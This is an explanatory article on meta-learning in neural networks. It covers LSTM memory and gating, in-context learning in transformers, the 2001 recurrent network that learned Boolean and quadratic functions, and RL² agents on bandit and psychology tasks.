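# Meta-learning and recurrence in neural networks: what they enable and how they are understood

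## How a network with fixed weights can learn

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a machine-learning system on many related tasks so that it learns the next one faster or better. Ordinary training aims at a single task. A network trained on photographs to tell cats from dogs can become very good at it and still be useless for telling cats from horses, although both tasks involve recognizing much the same features, such as noses, ears and outlines. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use that example to define the field. They treat "cats or dogs" as one task in a task distribution (a family of tasks, with a probability for each) and test how well the system does on an unfamiliar task from that family after only a few examples.

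A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, but some trained networks can then learn new things while their weights stay fixed. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and two colleagues trained a network that could learn new mathematical functions this way. Present-day language models do something similar when a user gives them a few worked examples and they continue the pattern.

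### Weights and state

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and passes a list of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. When its weights are frozen, it has to keep what it learns in this state. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) distinguishes short-term memory, held in the network's temporary activity, from long-term memory, held in its slowly changing weights.

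Two equations describe any recurrent network:

$$s_t = g(x_t, s_{t-1})$$

$$y_t = f(x_t, s_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $s_{t-1}$ is the state from the previous step, $s_t$ is the new state and $y_t$ is the output, such as a forecast or a choice of action. The weights determine the functions $f$ and $g$, which stay the same at every step. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that once the weights and the starting state are fixed, the two equations define a state machine, which can itself be a learning algorithm. For example, a program that forecasts coin tosses could keep two counters as its state, one for heads and one for tails. After each toss, $g$ adds one to the matching counter, and $f$ turns the counters into a forecast. The forecasts improve as the program runs, even though its code doesn't change.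 In a trained network, $f$ and $g$ aren't written by hand, so training has to find weights that produce them.

For a long time, it was hard to train recurrent networks to use information from many steps earlier. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps of the sequence, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, less than 0.00003 of the signal remains after a hundred steps; with 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber addressed this with the LSTM, a recurrent network built from memory cells. Each cell feeds its content back to itself with a multiplier of exactly 1, which keeps the signal from fading or exploding, so the network could learn to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

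Gates control access to the cells. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. The input gate sets how much new information enters a cell, and the output gate sets how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives. Gers and colleagues added a forget gate in 2000, according to the tutorial *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023). A cell's new content is then the old content times the forget gate, plus a candidate value times the input gate. Each component has its own gates, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, so the network can keep one number unchanged while it overwrites another.

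Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do without recurrence. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built them around attention, which works like a soft lookup. Every position in the sequence produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. An attention head compares the query at the current position with the keys at all positions so far, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. It scales the results and turns them into positive shares that sum to one. Its output is the mix of the values in those shares. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key, the whole operation is

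$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A recurrent network's state has a fixed size, so the network has to select what to keep at each step, and it can't recover what $g$ discards. A transformer keeps an entry for every earlier position, up to the limit of its context window, and can select the relevant ones later. To predict a coin's next toss, for example, a recurrent network needs something like a running count, while a transformer can recount the earlier tosses each time.

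For a sequence of length $n$ and a network of width $d$, Vaswani and colleagues give the computation in an attention layer, which keeps the whole sequence available, as proportional to $n^2 d$, and that in a recurrent layer as proportional to $n d^2$. Attention therefore takes less computation than recurrence when $n$ is smaller than $d$, and more when $n$ is larger. But attention lets information pass between any two positions in one step, while a recurrent network may need up to $n$ steps.

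### The training recipe

Nothing said so far makes a network learn anything useful while it runs. That comes from the way its developers train it. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a theoretical report from DeepMind, set out a recipe that fits recurrent networks and transformers alike:

1. Draw a task at random from the task distribution, for example a coin with some particular bias. The network does not receive the bias.
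2. Clear the memory. Set the state to the same starting value every time, or empty the context.
3. Run an episode. Feed in data from the task one item at a time, and have the network forecast each item before it arrives.
4. Score every forecast. The usual score is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If heads comes up after a forecast of 0.9 for heads, the loss is 0.11; after a forecast of 0.1 it is 2.30.
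5. Add up the losses, usually over a batch of episodes, and change the weights a little in the direction that lowers the total.
6. Repeat with new tasks until the total stops falling.

Afterwards the weights stay as they are, and the real test is on tasks held back from training.

The steps in this list train the network to learn within an episode only indirectly. The network never gets a label for the task, its memory is cleared between episodes, and a forecast that suits one coin does badly on another. The only clue to the current task is what has already happened in the episode, so weights that use it get a lower loss than weights that don't. Scoring the early forecasts along with the late ones also favours fast learning over slow. Ortega and colleagues show mathematically that a network that fully minimised this loss would make the same forecasts as exact Bayesian inference. The drawback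 is that this fast learning requires a lot of data and computing during training.

Learning happens in two loops. The outer loop is slow training across many tasks, which changes the weights. The inner loop is fast learning within one episode, which changes only the state or the context. In-context learning is improvement at a task from information in the current input, with the weights unchanged.

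*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used the name "in-context learning" for the inner loop of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next piece of text, not on tasks drawn one by one, but ordinary text is full of small tasks that recur within a passage. On a set of trivia questions, the model scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with more examples. The answer to one trivia question rarely helps with the next, so the examples probably did more to show what kind of answer was wanted than to supply knowledge. The paper left open whether such a model learns a new task from scratch or recognises one it met in training, and its terms were meant to cover both.

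Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) take a wider view still in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, arguing that any sequence task in which earlier context helps with later predictions calls for a kind of in-context learning. Their minimal case is a network that receives a list of numbers and has to reproduce it after a delay. They grant that this hardly seems to count as "learning", but a network trained on the task can store and repeat lists that never occurred in training. On this view, simple recall and learning a new function lie on one scale, which makes it all the more important to ask how far along that scale a given system gets.

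Meta-learning can also train a network to adapt by changing its weights. The best-known method of this kind is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Its inner loop takes one or a few steps of ordinary training on the new task. From starting weights $\theta$, a single step on task $i$ with loss $L_i$ gives $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer loop then measures how well the adapted weights do on fresh data from the same task, and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the sum of the losses $L_i(\theta_i')$ over many tasks. MAML learns good starting weights but uses a learning procedure its designers chose in advance, gradient descent, whereas a network that learns in its state has to acquire the procedure during training. One advantage of gradient descent is that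 a user can keep training on the new task for as long as it helps. Finn and colleagues also reported that MAML was better than recurrent learners of the time at classifying images from a few examples.

### One coin, two learners

If a coin gives three heads and one tail in four tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss depends on the population of coins it came from. For a meta-trained network, that population is the coins it trained on.

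Suppose the biases of the training coins (their chances of heads) were spread evenly from 0 to 1. This distribution, before any toss, is the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each bias by the probability that such a coin would produce the observed tosses, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. For a coin of bias $p$, the probability of three heads and a tail is proportional to $p^3(1-p)$. This is highest at 0.75, but a wide range of biases remains plausible. The best forecast of heads is the average bias under the posterior, (3+1)/(4+2) = 0.67. In general, the forecast is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two.

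Now suppose that every training coin had a bias of either 0.9 or 0.1, equally often. A 0.9 coin produces these four tosses in this order with probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729, and a 0.1 coin does so with probability 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009. The posterior probability of the 0.9 coin is 0.0729/0.0738, or about 98.8%. The forecast is 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 0.89.

| Tosses so far | Best forecast of heads, biases spread evenly | Best forecast of heads, biases 0.9 or 0.1 |
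|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 heads, 0 tails | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 60 heads, 40 tails | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Each learner makes the best forecast for its own family of coins. The same training method, applied to the same network, would push it towards either learner's forecasts, depending on the training tasks.

The two learners also need to remember different things. When the biases are evenly spread, the order of the tosses does not matter, so the learner needs only the counts of heads and tails. These counts are a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything needed for the forecast. When there are only two possible coins, the difference between the counts is enough, because every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 coin by nine and every tail divides them by nine. This is why two heads and no tails give the same forecast as three heads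 and one tail in the last column, but not in the middle one.

A very small experiment suggests that trained networks do store such summaries. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM of 20 cells on sequences of ten coin tosses, then plotted its states in two dimensions. The plot closely resembles the grid that theory predicts, with one node for each pair of heads and tails counts, so that heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same node. However, training does not force a network to find the smallest possible summary, and two runs from different random starts can end up with different state machines. The theory also gives no guarantee for sequences longer than those in training.

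The last row of the table shows a more basic limit. A coin of bias 0.6 gives sixty heads in a hundred tosses on average. The learner from the evenly spread family forecasts about 0.6, but the ideal learner from the two-coin family forecasts 0.90. More tosses will not help the second learner, because its prior gave a bias of 0.6 no probability and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) found that input alone could adapt two frozen networks to a single coin from their training family but not to a different family of coins. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on coins whose biases were spread evenly, then searched for a short prefix to place before the tosses. When the new task was a single coin of bias 0.2, a prefix of six freely adjustable vectors made both networks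 predict optimally. When it was an equal mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, no prefix worked, even with 25 vectors, though retraining all the weights did. Theory explains why prefixes made of real tosses fail, because any run of heads and tails turns an even prior into a posterior with a single peak, and the mixture needs two. That argument doesn't cover the adjustable vectors, which correspond to no possible toss, so their failure is an experimental finding.

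For a coin, we can work out by hand what a learner should do. We can't do this for larger systems, so we have to ask four questions instead. What does the state or context store? What procedure turns it into a forecast or an action? Is the only evidence for that procedure that the outputs match, or has someone found it inside the network and shown that altering it alters the behaviour? On which tasks, or after how many steps, does the learning break down?

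## The 2001 recurrent network that learned to fit functions

Researchers knew that a recurrent network could learn with fixed weights before they had a good way to train one to do it. Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate most of the learning algorithms then in use. They also converted a network that learns by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight should change, into one whose weights never change.

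Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, explain how to convert a single connection with a changing weight into a network with fixed weights. An ordinary learning rule calculates the connection's new weight from its old weight, the signals at its two ends and an error. A second network can approximate that calculation if a feedback loop supplies the old weight at each step. A unit that multiplies the input by the number in the loop then replaces the original connection. The connection's weight becomes part of the network's state, and the fixed weights contain the learning rule. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, presented a method for designing such networks to learn any function from a possibly very large set.

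In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell used training to find a network's learning rule, so a designer didn't have to supply one. They reasoned that any recurrent network is already a learner, because its past inputs affect its later outputs. A network with random weights learns very poorly, but its error changes smoothly with its weights, so gradient descent can improve the learning rule that the weights encode.

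Earlier attempts to discover learning rules mostly used genetic algorithms, which try many variants and keep the best. Hochreiter and colleagues considered that infeasible for large networks. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, had proposed a recurrent network that could read and modify its own weights, but it needed special units to do so. The 2001 method required only a different arrangement of the training data, without special units or a new training algorithm. Prokhorov, Feldkamp and Tyukin (2002), in *Adaptive behavior with fixed weights in RNN*, called this kind of adaptation "a natural consequence of prior training".

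### The previous answer as an input

Each training sequence came from one function $f$. At step $j$ the network received the current argument $x(j)$ and the correct answer for the previous step, $y(j-1)$, and had to output $y(j) = f(x(j))$. Suppose the function is AND, which gives 1 only if both arguments are 1. At the first step the network receives the arguments (1, 1) and can only guess. At the second step it receives new arguments, say (0, 1), and the answer to the first step, 1. It can now connect (1, 1) with 1 if its state has kept those arguments from the first step.

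The input can't include the current answer, because the network could then get a perfect score by copying the answer to its output without learning anything about the function. The training program used the current answer only to calculate the squared error at each step, and it reset the network's state after each sequence. Later researchers trained agents in much the same way, using rewards instead of correct answers.

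During the tests, the network still received each correct answer one step late. *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, a later work on models of biological networks, criticises this line of research for relying on a constant supply of answers to keep the network from unlearning the task. The 2001 experiments therefore show that a network can learn a function and follow it while being corrected, but not how long it would remember the function once the corrections stopped.

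### Boolean, semi-linear and quadratic functions

Hochreiter and colleagues used three families of functions, each with two arguments:

- Boolean functions, whose arguments and answers are all 0 or 1. There are sixteen of them, including AND, OR and XOR (1 if exactly one argument is 1).
- Semi-linear functions, $y = 0.5\,(1 + \tanh(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3))$, with each $w$ drawn at random between −1 and 1. A single artificial neuron can calculate any of these.
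- Quadratic functions, $y = ax_1^2 + bx_2^2 + cx_1x_2 + dx_1 + ex_2 + f$, with the six coefficients drawn from the same range and the answers scaled to lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

For the first two families, the network was an LSTM with six memory cells and six ordinary hidden units. The quadratic functions needed twelve memory cells, six ordinary units and a second hidden layer of 40 units, for a total of 5,373 weights. In the table, an epoch is one pass through all the training sequences, and the last column gives how many steps the trained network took to learn a new function.

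| Family | Training sequences | Examples in each | Epochs | Mean squared error, test | Steps to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean, without XOR and its negation | 128 | 64 | 1,000 | 0.038 | 6 |
| Boolean, all sixteen | 256 | 256 | 800 | 0.0058 | 6 |
| Semi-linear, short sequences | 128 | 64 | 10,000 | 0.0008 | 10 |
| Semi-linear, long sequences | 128 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.0025 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 128 | 100, later 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.00068 | 35 |

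The two papers differ slightly. Younger and colleagues report ten steps for the full Boolean family, and for the quadratics they report 30 examples in their abstract but 35 in their table.

The Boolean learner was about as fast as possible. Two Boolean arguments can form only four different pairs, and it takes 8.3 random draws on average to see all four. The quadratic learner was further from the limit. It needed about 35 examples, while six well-chosen ones are enough to calculate the six coefficients exactly. Training it took 25,000 epochs, which comes to between 320 million and 3.2 billion examples at 100 to 1,000 examples per sequence.

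We can't tell from the Boolean results whether the network learned the family or only the functions in the training set, because the test sequences used the same sixteen functions. For the other two families the test functions were new, and the network did almost as well on them as in training, so it had not just memorised the 128 training functions. On quadratics, for example, the error was 0.00061 in training and 0.00068 in testing. But the papers include no tests with coefficients outside the training range, or with other kinds of function.

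The quadratic learner's accuracy is harder to judge. An error of 0.00068 means its answers were typically off by about 0.026. If one fixed scaling mapped every possible quadratic into the range from 0.2 to 0.8, most answers would lie close to 0.5, and a network that always output 0.5 would have an error of only about 0.0018. The papers don't describe the scaling or report the error of such a constant guess. Hochreiter and colleagues wrote that they knew of no iterative learning algorithm with comparable performance, but they published no direct comparison.

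They also concluded that longer sequences lead to slower but more exact learning, because the first few errors matter less in a long sequence. In the semi-linear results, learning was slower, taking 50 steps instead of 10. The evidence on exactness is mixed. The largest error remaining after learning fell from 0.07 to 0.05, but the average test error rose from 0.0008 to 0.0025, even though the early errors were averaged over many more steps.

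### Why the other recurrent networks failed

Before trying all sixteen Boolean functions, Hochreiter and colleagues compared several kinds of network on the fourteen easier ones. An Elman network (an early recurrent design without gates) with 15 hidden units failed after 5,000 epochs, and a fully recurrent network with 20 units failed after 40,000. Another fully recurrent network, with 10 units and a different training method, had a test error of 0.21 after 20,000 epochs, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. The LSTM reached 0.038 in 1,000 epochs.

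Their explanation starts from the fact that every example in a sequence contains equal information about the function. Swapping an early example with a late one should therefore make no difference to what the network knows at the end. But an early answer affects the final output only through all the states in between, and each step multiplies its effect by some factor, just as it does with the error signal in training. For early and late examples to have equal influence, the logarithms of these factors have to cancel out on average between any two steps $i$ and $j$:

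$$\sum_{l=i+1}^{j} E\left[\log\left|\frac{\partial s_{l+1}}{\partial s_l}\right|\right] = 0$$

The simplest way to do this is to make every factor exactly 1, as the feedback loop in an LSTM memory cell does. Younger and colleagues considered input gates just as necessary, because a cell that keeps everything it receives must also be able to block irrelevant input.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the 20-unit network, because its training method sent the error signal back only two steps, which gave it little chance of learning to retain information for longer. Ungated networks can also do better than they did in 2001. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained a much larger Elman network, with three layers of width 256, on sequences of examples from linear functions. It learned to answer questions about new functions from the examples, although a transformer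 made smaller errors.

A network with memory cells can also be sensitive to the order of its examples. In *Are LSTMs Good Few-Shot Learners?*, Huisman, Moerland and colleagues (2023) returned to the 2001 method and found that an LSTM did better than MAML at fitting sine waves from a few examples, but worse at classifying images. They suspected that one cause was the LSTM's dependence on the order of the examples, even though the examples form a set. The other was that the same state has to both represent the current image and carry out the learning, which may call for different networks. Their modified LSTM, which averages over the examples and separates the two jobs, did substantially better.

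### How gates learn what to keep

Gates protect a memory only if they open and close at the right moments, and the network has to learn this too. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, argue that the usual account of gated networks skips this step. They illustrate it with the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Its update gate $z_t$ mixes the old state with a candidate $\tilde{s}_t$ for the new one:

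$$s_t = z_t\, s_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\, \tilde{s}_t$$

When $z_t$ is close to 1, the old state survives. The signal that teaches the gate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \delta_t\,(s_{t-1} - \tilde{s}_t)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\delta_t$ is the error signal that reaches step $t$ from the end of the sequence. That signal has to travel back through all the later steps, and it fades if their gates aren't already close to 1. The gates that would keep the signal alive need the signal in order to learn.

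Fan and colleagues tested this with sequences in which only the first and last symbols mattered. The network had to report which of two groups these symbols came from and whether they were the same. On long sequences, GRUs and LSTMs with ten units fell to about 50% accuracy, which a network can reach by recognising the group and guessing whether the symbols match. The researchers then changed 20% of the training sequences so that both relevant symbols fell within the last ten positions. Accuracy on the long-range task rose to roughly 90% or more. An ungated network stayed near 50%, even with 24 units.

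The short-range examples help because a network uses the same gate weights at every step. Once a gate has learned to ignore filler symbols over a gap of five steps, it can ignore them over a gap of ninety. When only one group had short-range examples, accuracy on the other group also improved, to about 70–85% on the longer sequences. In one GRU run with 100-step sequences, the largest error signals reaching the early steps were around $10^{-12}$ without short-range examples and between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ with them. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether the stronger signals cause the success.

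The 2001 experiments probably supplied short-range examples by accident. With four possible pairs of Boolean arguments, the current pair has a one-in-four chance of matching the previous one, and when it does, the network needs to look back only one step. The 2001 LSTM also had an easier start than the networks in the new study. It had no forget gate, so its cells kept their contents by default, and Hochreiter and colleagues set the input gates to start mostly closed.

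### What the memory cells contained

Younger and colleagues wrote that it is very difficult to take a recurrent network apart and extract its rules, but they looked at the output of the memory cells. In the Boolean learner, four units formed a binary code for the sixteen functions. The researchers interpreted this as a way of numbering the functions and pointed out that it would only work for small families of functions.

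The four units could instead have been storing the function's answers, since four answers, one for each pair of arguments, completely define a Boolean function of two arguments. A network that did this could learn functions that were not in its training set, which would be impossible for a network that only numbered the functions it was trained on. Testing XOR on the network trained on fourteen functions might have distinguished between these possibilities, but neither paper reports this test.

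The semi-linear learner stored three continuous values, and the family has three parameters, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. We would expect this match if the network estimated the parameters, but it doesn't prove that the stored values were estimates of them.

The quadratic learner also stored continuous values, and it produced a signal that shrank roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the step number. The same fraction is used to update a running average. When the $n$th value arrives, the average moves by $1/n$ of the difference between the new value and the old average, so later differences count for less. Younger and colleagues believed that the network used its signal similarly, giving early errors more influence so that it learned faster. They did not alter the signal to see whether learning slowed down.

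A signal that depends only on the step number suits a function that stays the same for the whole sequence. If the function changed halfway through, the corrections would by then be too small to fit the new function quickly. Later gated networks can handle such changes. *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction* describes networks that adjust their effective learning rate when their environment changes, again with fixed weights.

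## Recurrent agents that learn to play slot machines

The 2001 network received the correct answer after every step, whatever it had guessed. By contrast, a gambler choosing among slot machines sees only what the chosen machine paid on each pull, and never finds out what the others would have paid.

In the bandit problem, a player chooses among several slot machines, or arms. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. Each arm pays out with its own fixed probability, which the player doesn't know. The player has a limited number of pulls and wants the largest total payout. On each pull, the player can exploit, by choosing the arm that looks best so far, or explore, by choosing a different one to learn more about it. Exploring too little can leave the player stuck on a mediocre arm, while exploring too much wastes pulls on bad ones.

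Regret measures the cost of not knowing the best arm from the start. If $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm pulled at step $t$, the regret after $T$ pulls is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

If two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret. A player who chooses at random for 100 pulls has a regret of 25 on average.

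*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) adapted the 2001 method to this kind of problem at about the same time. Both used reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system with rewards instead of correct answers. The name RL² refers to using one RL algorithm, the outer loop, to learn another, the inner loop.

### Why it pays to explore

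At each step, the network receives its last action, the resulting reward, and anything it can observe about its surroundings. It needs both the action and the reward, because it can learn little from a reward of 1 without knowing which arm produced it. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance. In tasks that allow several attempts, the network's state carries over from one attempt to the next.

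The outer loop makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed it were higher than expected. Exploration is worthwhile because these rewards include those from later in the episode, not just the next one.

Suppose a player knows that one arm pays 55% of the time and that the other arm's probability of paying is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. With one pull left, the first arm is the better choice, because it pays with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.50. With ten pulls left, the player can try the second arm once, stay with it if it pays, and otherwise return to the first. The trial pays half the time, and a payout raises the best estimate of the second arm's probability to 2/3, by the same formula as for the coins. Each of the nine remaining pulls is then worth 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.608 on average. The expected total for all ten pulls is about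 5.98, compared with 5.5 for always pulling the first arm.

Neither group had to program a rule for when to try the second arm. The network learns to try it when enough pulls remain because it is trained on reward from the whole episode. If it were trained on the next reward alone, it would learn to avoid that arm.

### RL² against hand-designed strategies

Duan and colleagues trained networks of 256 GRU units on bandits whose payout probabilities they drew evenly from 0 to 1. They compared the results with several established strategies, including these three:

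- The Gittins index gives each arm a score that combines its record with the value of learning more about it, and the player pulls the arm with the highest score. This is optimal if play never ends and later rewards count for steadily less.
- Thompson sampling draws one plausible payout probability for each arm from the posterior, and the player pulls the arm with the highest draw.
- UCB1 (UCB stands for upper confidence bound) adds a bonus of $c\sqrt{2\log t / T_i}$ to the average payout of arm $i$, where $T_i$ is the number of times the player has pulled it and $c$ is adjustable. Arms with few pulls get a larger bonus.

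The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits.

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Gittins | Thompson | UCB1 | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 437.8 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

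With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² scored slightly more than the Gittins index. This doesn't mean that it beat an optimal player, because the Gittins index is guaranteed to be optimal only for endless play, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. RL² also had the advantage of training for exactly 100 pulls.

With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² scored well below the Gittins strategy, at 438.9 against 463.7. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy's choices, and it then did as well as the strategy itself. So a network of this kind can play well for 500 pulls, but the outer loop, which trained it by reward, didn't find the weights for it. This may be partly because training discounted later rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 100 pulls ahead counted for only 37% of its value.

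The same pattern appeared in harder tasks, small random worlds with ten locations and five actions, where an action also affects where the agent goes next. With ten attempts at each world, RL² scored 156.2 and the best hand-designed method scored 150.2. With a hundred attempts, RL² scored 1,913.7 and the best hand-designed method scored 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think RL² did well with only ten attempts because it learned to stop exploring sooner when there was too little time to learn the whole world.

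They also trained an agent to find a target in small mazes from camera images, with two attempts at each maze. In new mazes, its successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, so it was using what it had seen. It did not improve further when it had five attempts, and it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random starting weights.

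### Paying for information

In an ordinary bandit, pulling a promising arm yields both money and information. Wang and colleagues designed an eleven-arm task that separates the two. In each episode of five pulls, one target arm always pays 5 and nine others always pay 1. The eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, equal to the target's number divided by ten, so a payout of 0.2 means that the target is arm 2. The target changes from episode to episode.

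The informative arm gives the lowest reward on the first pull, 0.55 on average, compared with (9 × 1 + 5)/10 = 1.4 for any other arm. But a player who starts with it can then pull the target four times, for an average total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. A player who instead tries the other arms one by one, and stays with the target once it turns up, averages only 11 and never finds the target in half the episodes.

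The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then the target arm every time. Thompson sampling never does this, even with the correct prior, because it only pulls arms that might be the best, and the informative arm is never the best.

Wang and colleagues helped their agent by giving each possible reward its own input line. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, used a nearly identical task without this encoding. Their RL² agent learned to pull the informative arm first but didn't use the information consistently. They solved this by splitting the agent into a recurrent part, which learned to predict the coming observations and rewards, and a second part, which learned from reward how to act on the first part's summary. This suggests that reward alone was too weak a signal to teach the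 network what to remember.

### How the training bandits shape the strategy

Wang and colleagues also trained agents on five families of two-armed bandits and tested each agent on all five. In one family, the two payout probabilities were independent. In the other four, they added up to 1, so a good left arm meant a bad right arm. The probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 in the easy family, 0.75 and 0.25 in the medium one, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the hard one. The remaining family allowed any pair that added up to 1.

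Agents trained on any of the correlated families did better on correlated bandits than the agent trained on independent arms, and about as well as the Gittins index. They did worse on independent arms, as we would expect from a strategy fitted to its training tasks. If both arms are poor, an agent that treats each failure on one arm as evidence for the other will keep switching between them.

Agents trained on the easy and medium families also did well on the wider correlated family, and on hard bandits they matched or slightly beat the agent trained on hard bandits. But the agent trained only on hard bandits did relatively badly on the other correlated families. Wang and colleagues suggested that training on hard bandits might produce a strategy more constrained by prior knowledge, perhaps because the original problem was so difficult.

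The difficulty of training is the more likely explanation, because an ideal player would behave identically in all four correlated families. When the probabilities add up to 1, a success on the left arm provides the same evidence as a failure on the right, so both arms are equally informative and there is no reason to explore. The best rule is to count the results that favour each arm and pull the one that is ahead. An agent that had fully learned the hard family would therefore also have played the others ideally. In the easy family, a single result multiplies the odds that the arm it favours is better by nine, which makes the rule easy to discover. In the hard family, it multiplies them by only 1.5, and good and bad choices earn much more similar rewards.

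A further experiment used payout probabilities that changed during the episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. When they change quickly, old results soon lose their value, so the player should give more weight to new ones. A standard model of animal learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, expresses this weight as a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

where $V$ is the estimated value of an arm and $r$ the latest reward. The trained agent had lower regret than this rule with its best fixed rate, 0.5, and lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling. Wang and colleagues then fitted the rule to the agent's choices and found higher learning rates in the fast-changing episodes. The same analysis of a player with a fixed rate correctly found no such difference. The fit also improved when they allowed for occasional unexplained choices, which suggests that the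 agent's procedure resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule without being identical to it.

### Two tasks from psychology

Psychologists distinguish two ways of learning from reward. In model-free learning, an agent repeats actions that led to reward, while in model-based learning, it plans ahead using its knowledge of how the world works. The two-step task is a common way to tell them apart.

In Wang and colleagues' version, the player first chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to place A 75% of the time and to place B otherwise, while action 2 has the opposite odds. One place pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the player has to find out which place pays out more often.

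A reward after an unlikely transition distinguishes model-free from model-based learning. Suppose action 2, which rarely leads to A, does so this time, and A gives a reward. A model-free learner will tend to repeat action 2 because a reward followed it, while a model-based learner will switch to action 1, which is more likely to lead to A. The trained agent switched to action 1, even though it had been trained with a model-free algorithm.

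This doesn't prove that the agent plans, because a model-free learner can produce the same pattern if it has a suitable internal description of the task. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network worked this way. Members of the group returned to the question in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and others, 2018), which examined the network's prediction errors, the differences between the reward it expected and the reward it got. A model-based learner's prediction errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's, and a model-free learner's for practically none. This rules out simple model-free learning, but probably not a strategy of working out which place is currently rewarding and then following a stored preference for that case.

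The second task comes from Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys in 1949. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it, even when the objects swapped sides. After several trials, Harlow brought in two new objects. Experienced monkeys had to guess the first time they saw a pair, but after that they always chose correctly.

Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen, and the agent chose one by turning to look at it. The test photographs had not appeared in training. From the second trial with a new pair, a well-trained agent always chose the rewarded picture, whether or not its first guess had been right. It had learned to use the result of the first trial rather than memorizing which pictures were rewarded. However, training was unreliable. Even with the best settings, only 43% of runs with a two-layer LSTM and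 26% with a single-layer LSTM reached top performance.

### What the agents keep in their state

In a bandit whose two payout probabilities add up to 1, an ideal player needs to remember only one number, the lead of one arm over the other. The 2018 paper contains evidence that the network stores something similar. When the network was trained on such bandits, its final states lay along a single curve, ordered by the arms' payout probabilities. The pattern was more complicated after training on independent arms, which require more memory.

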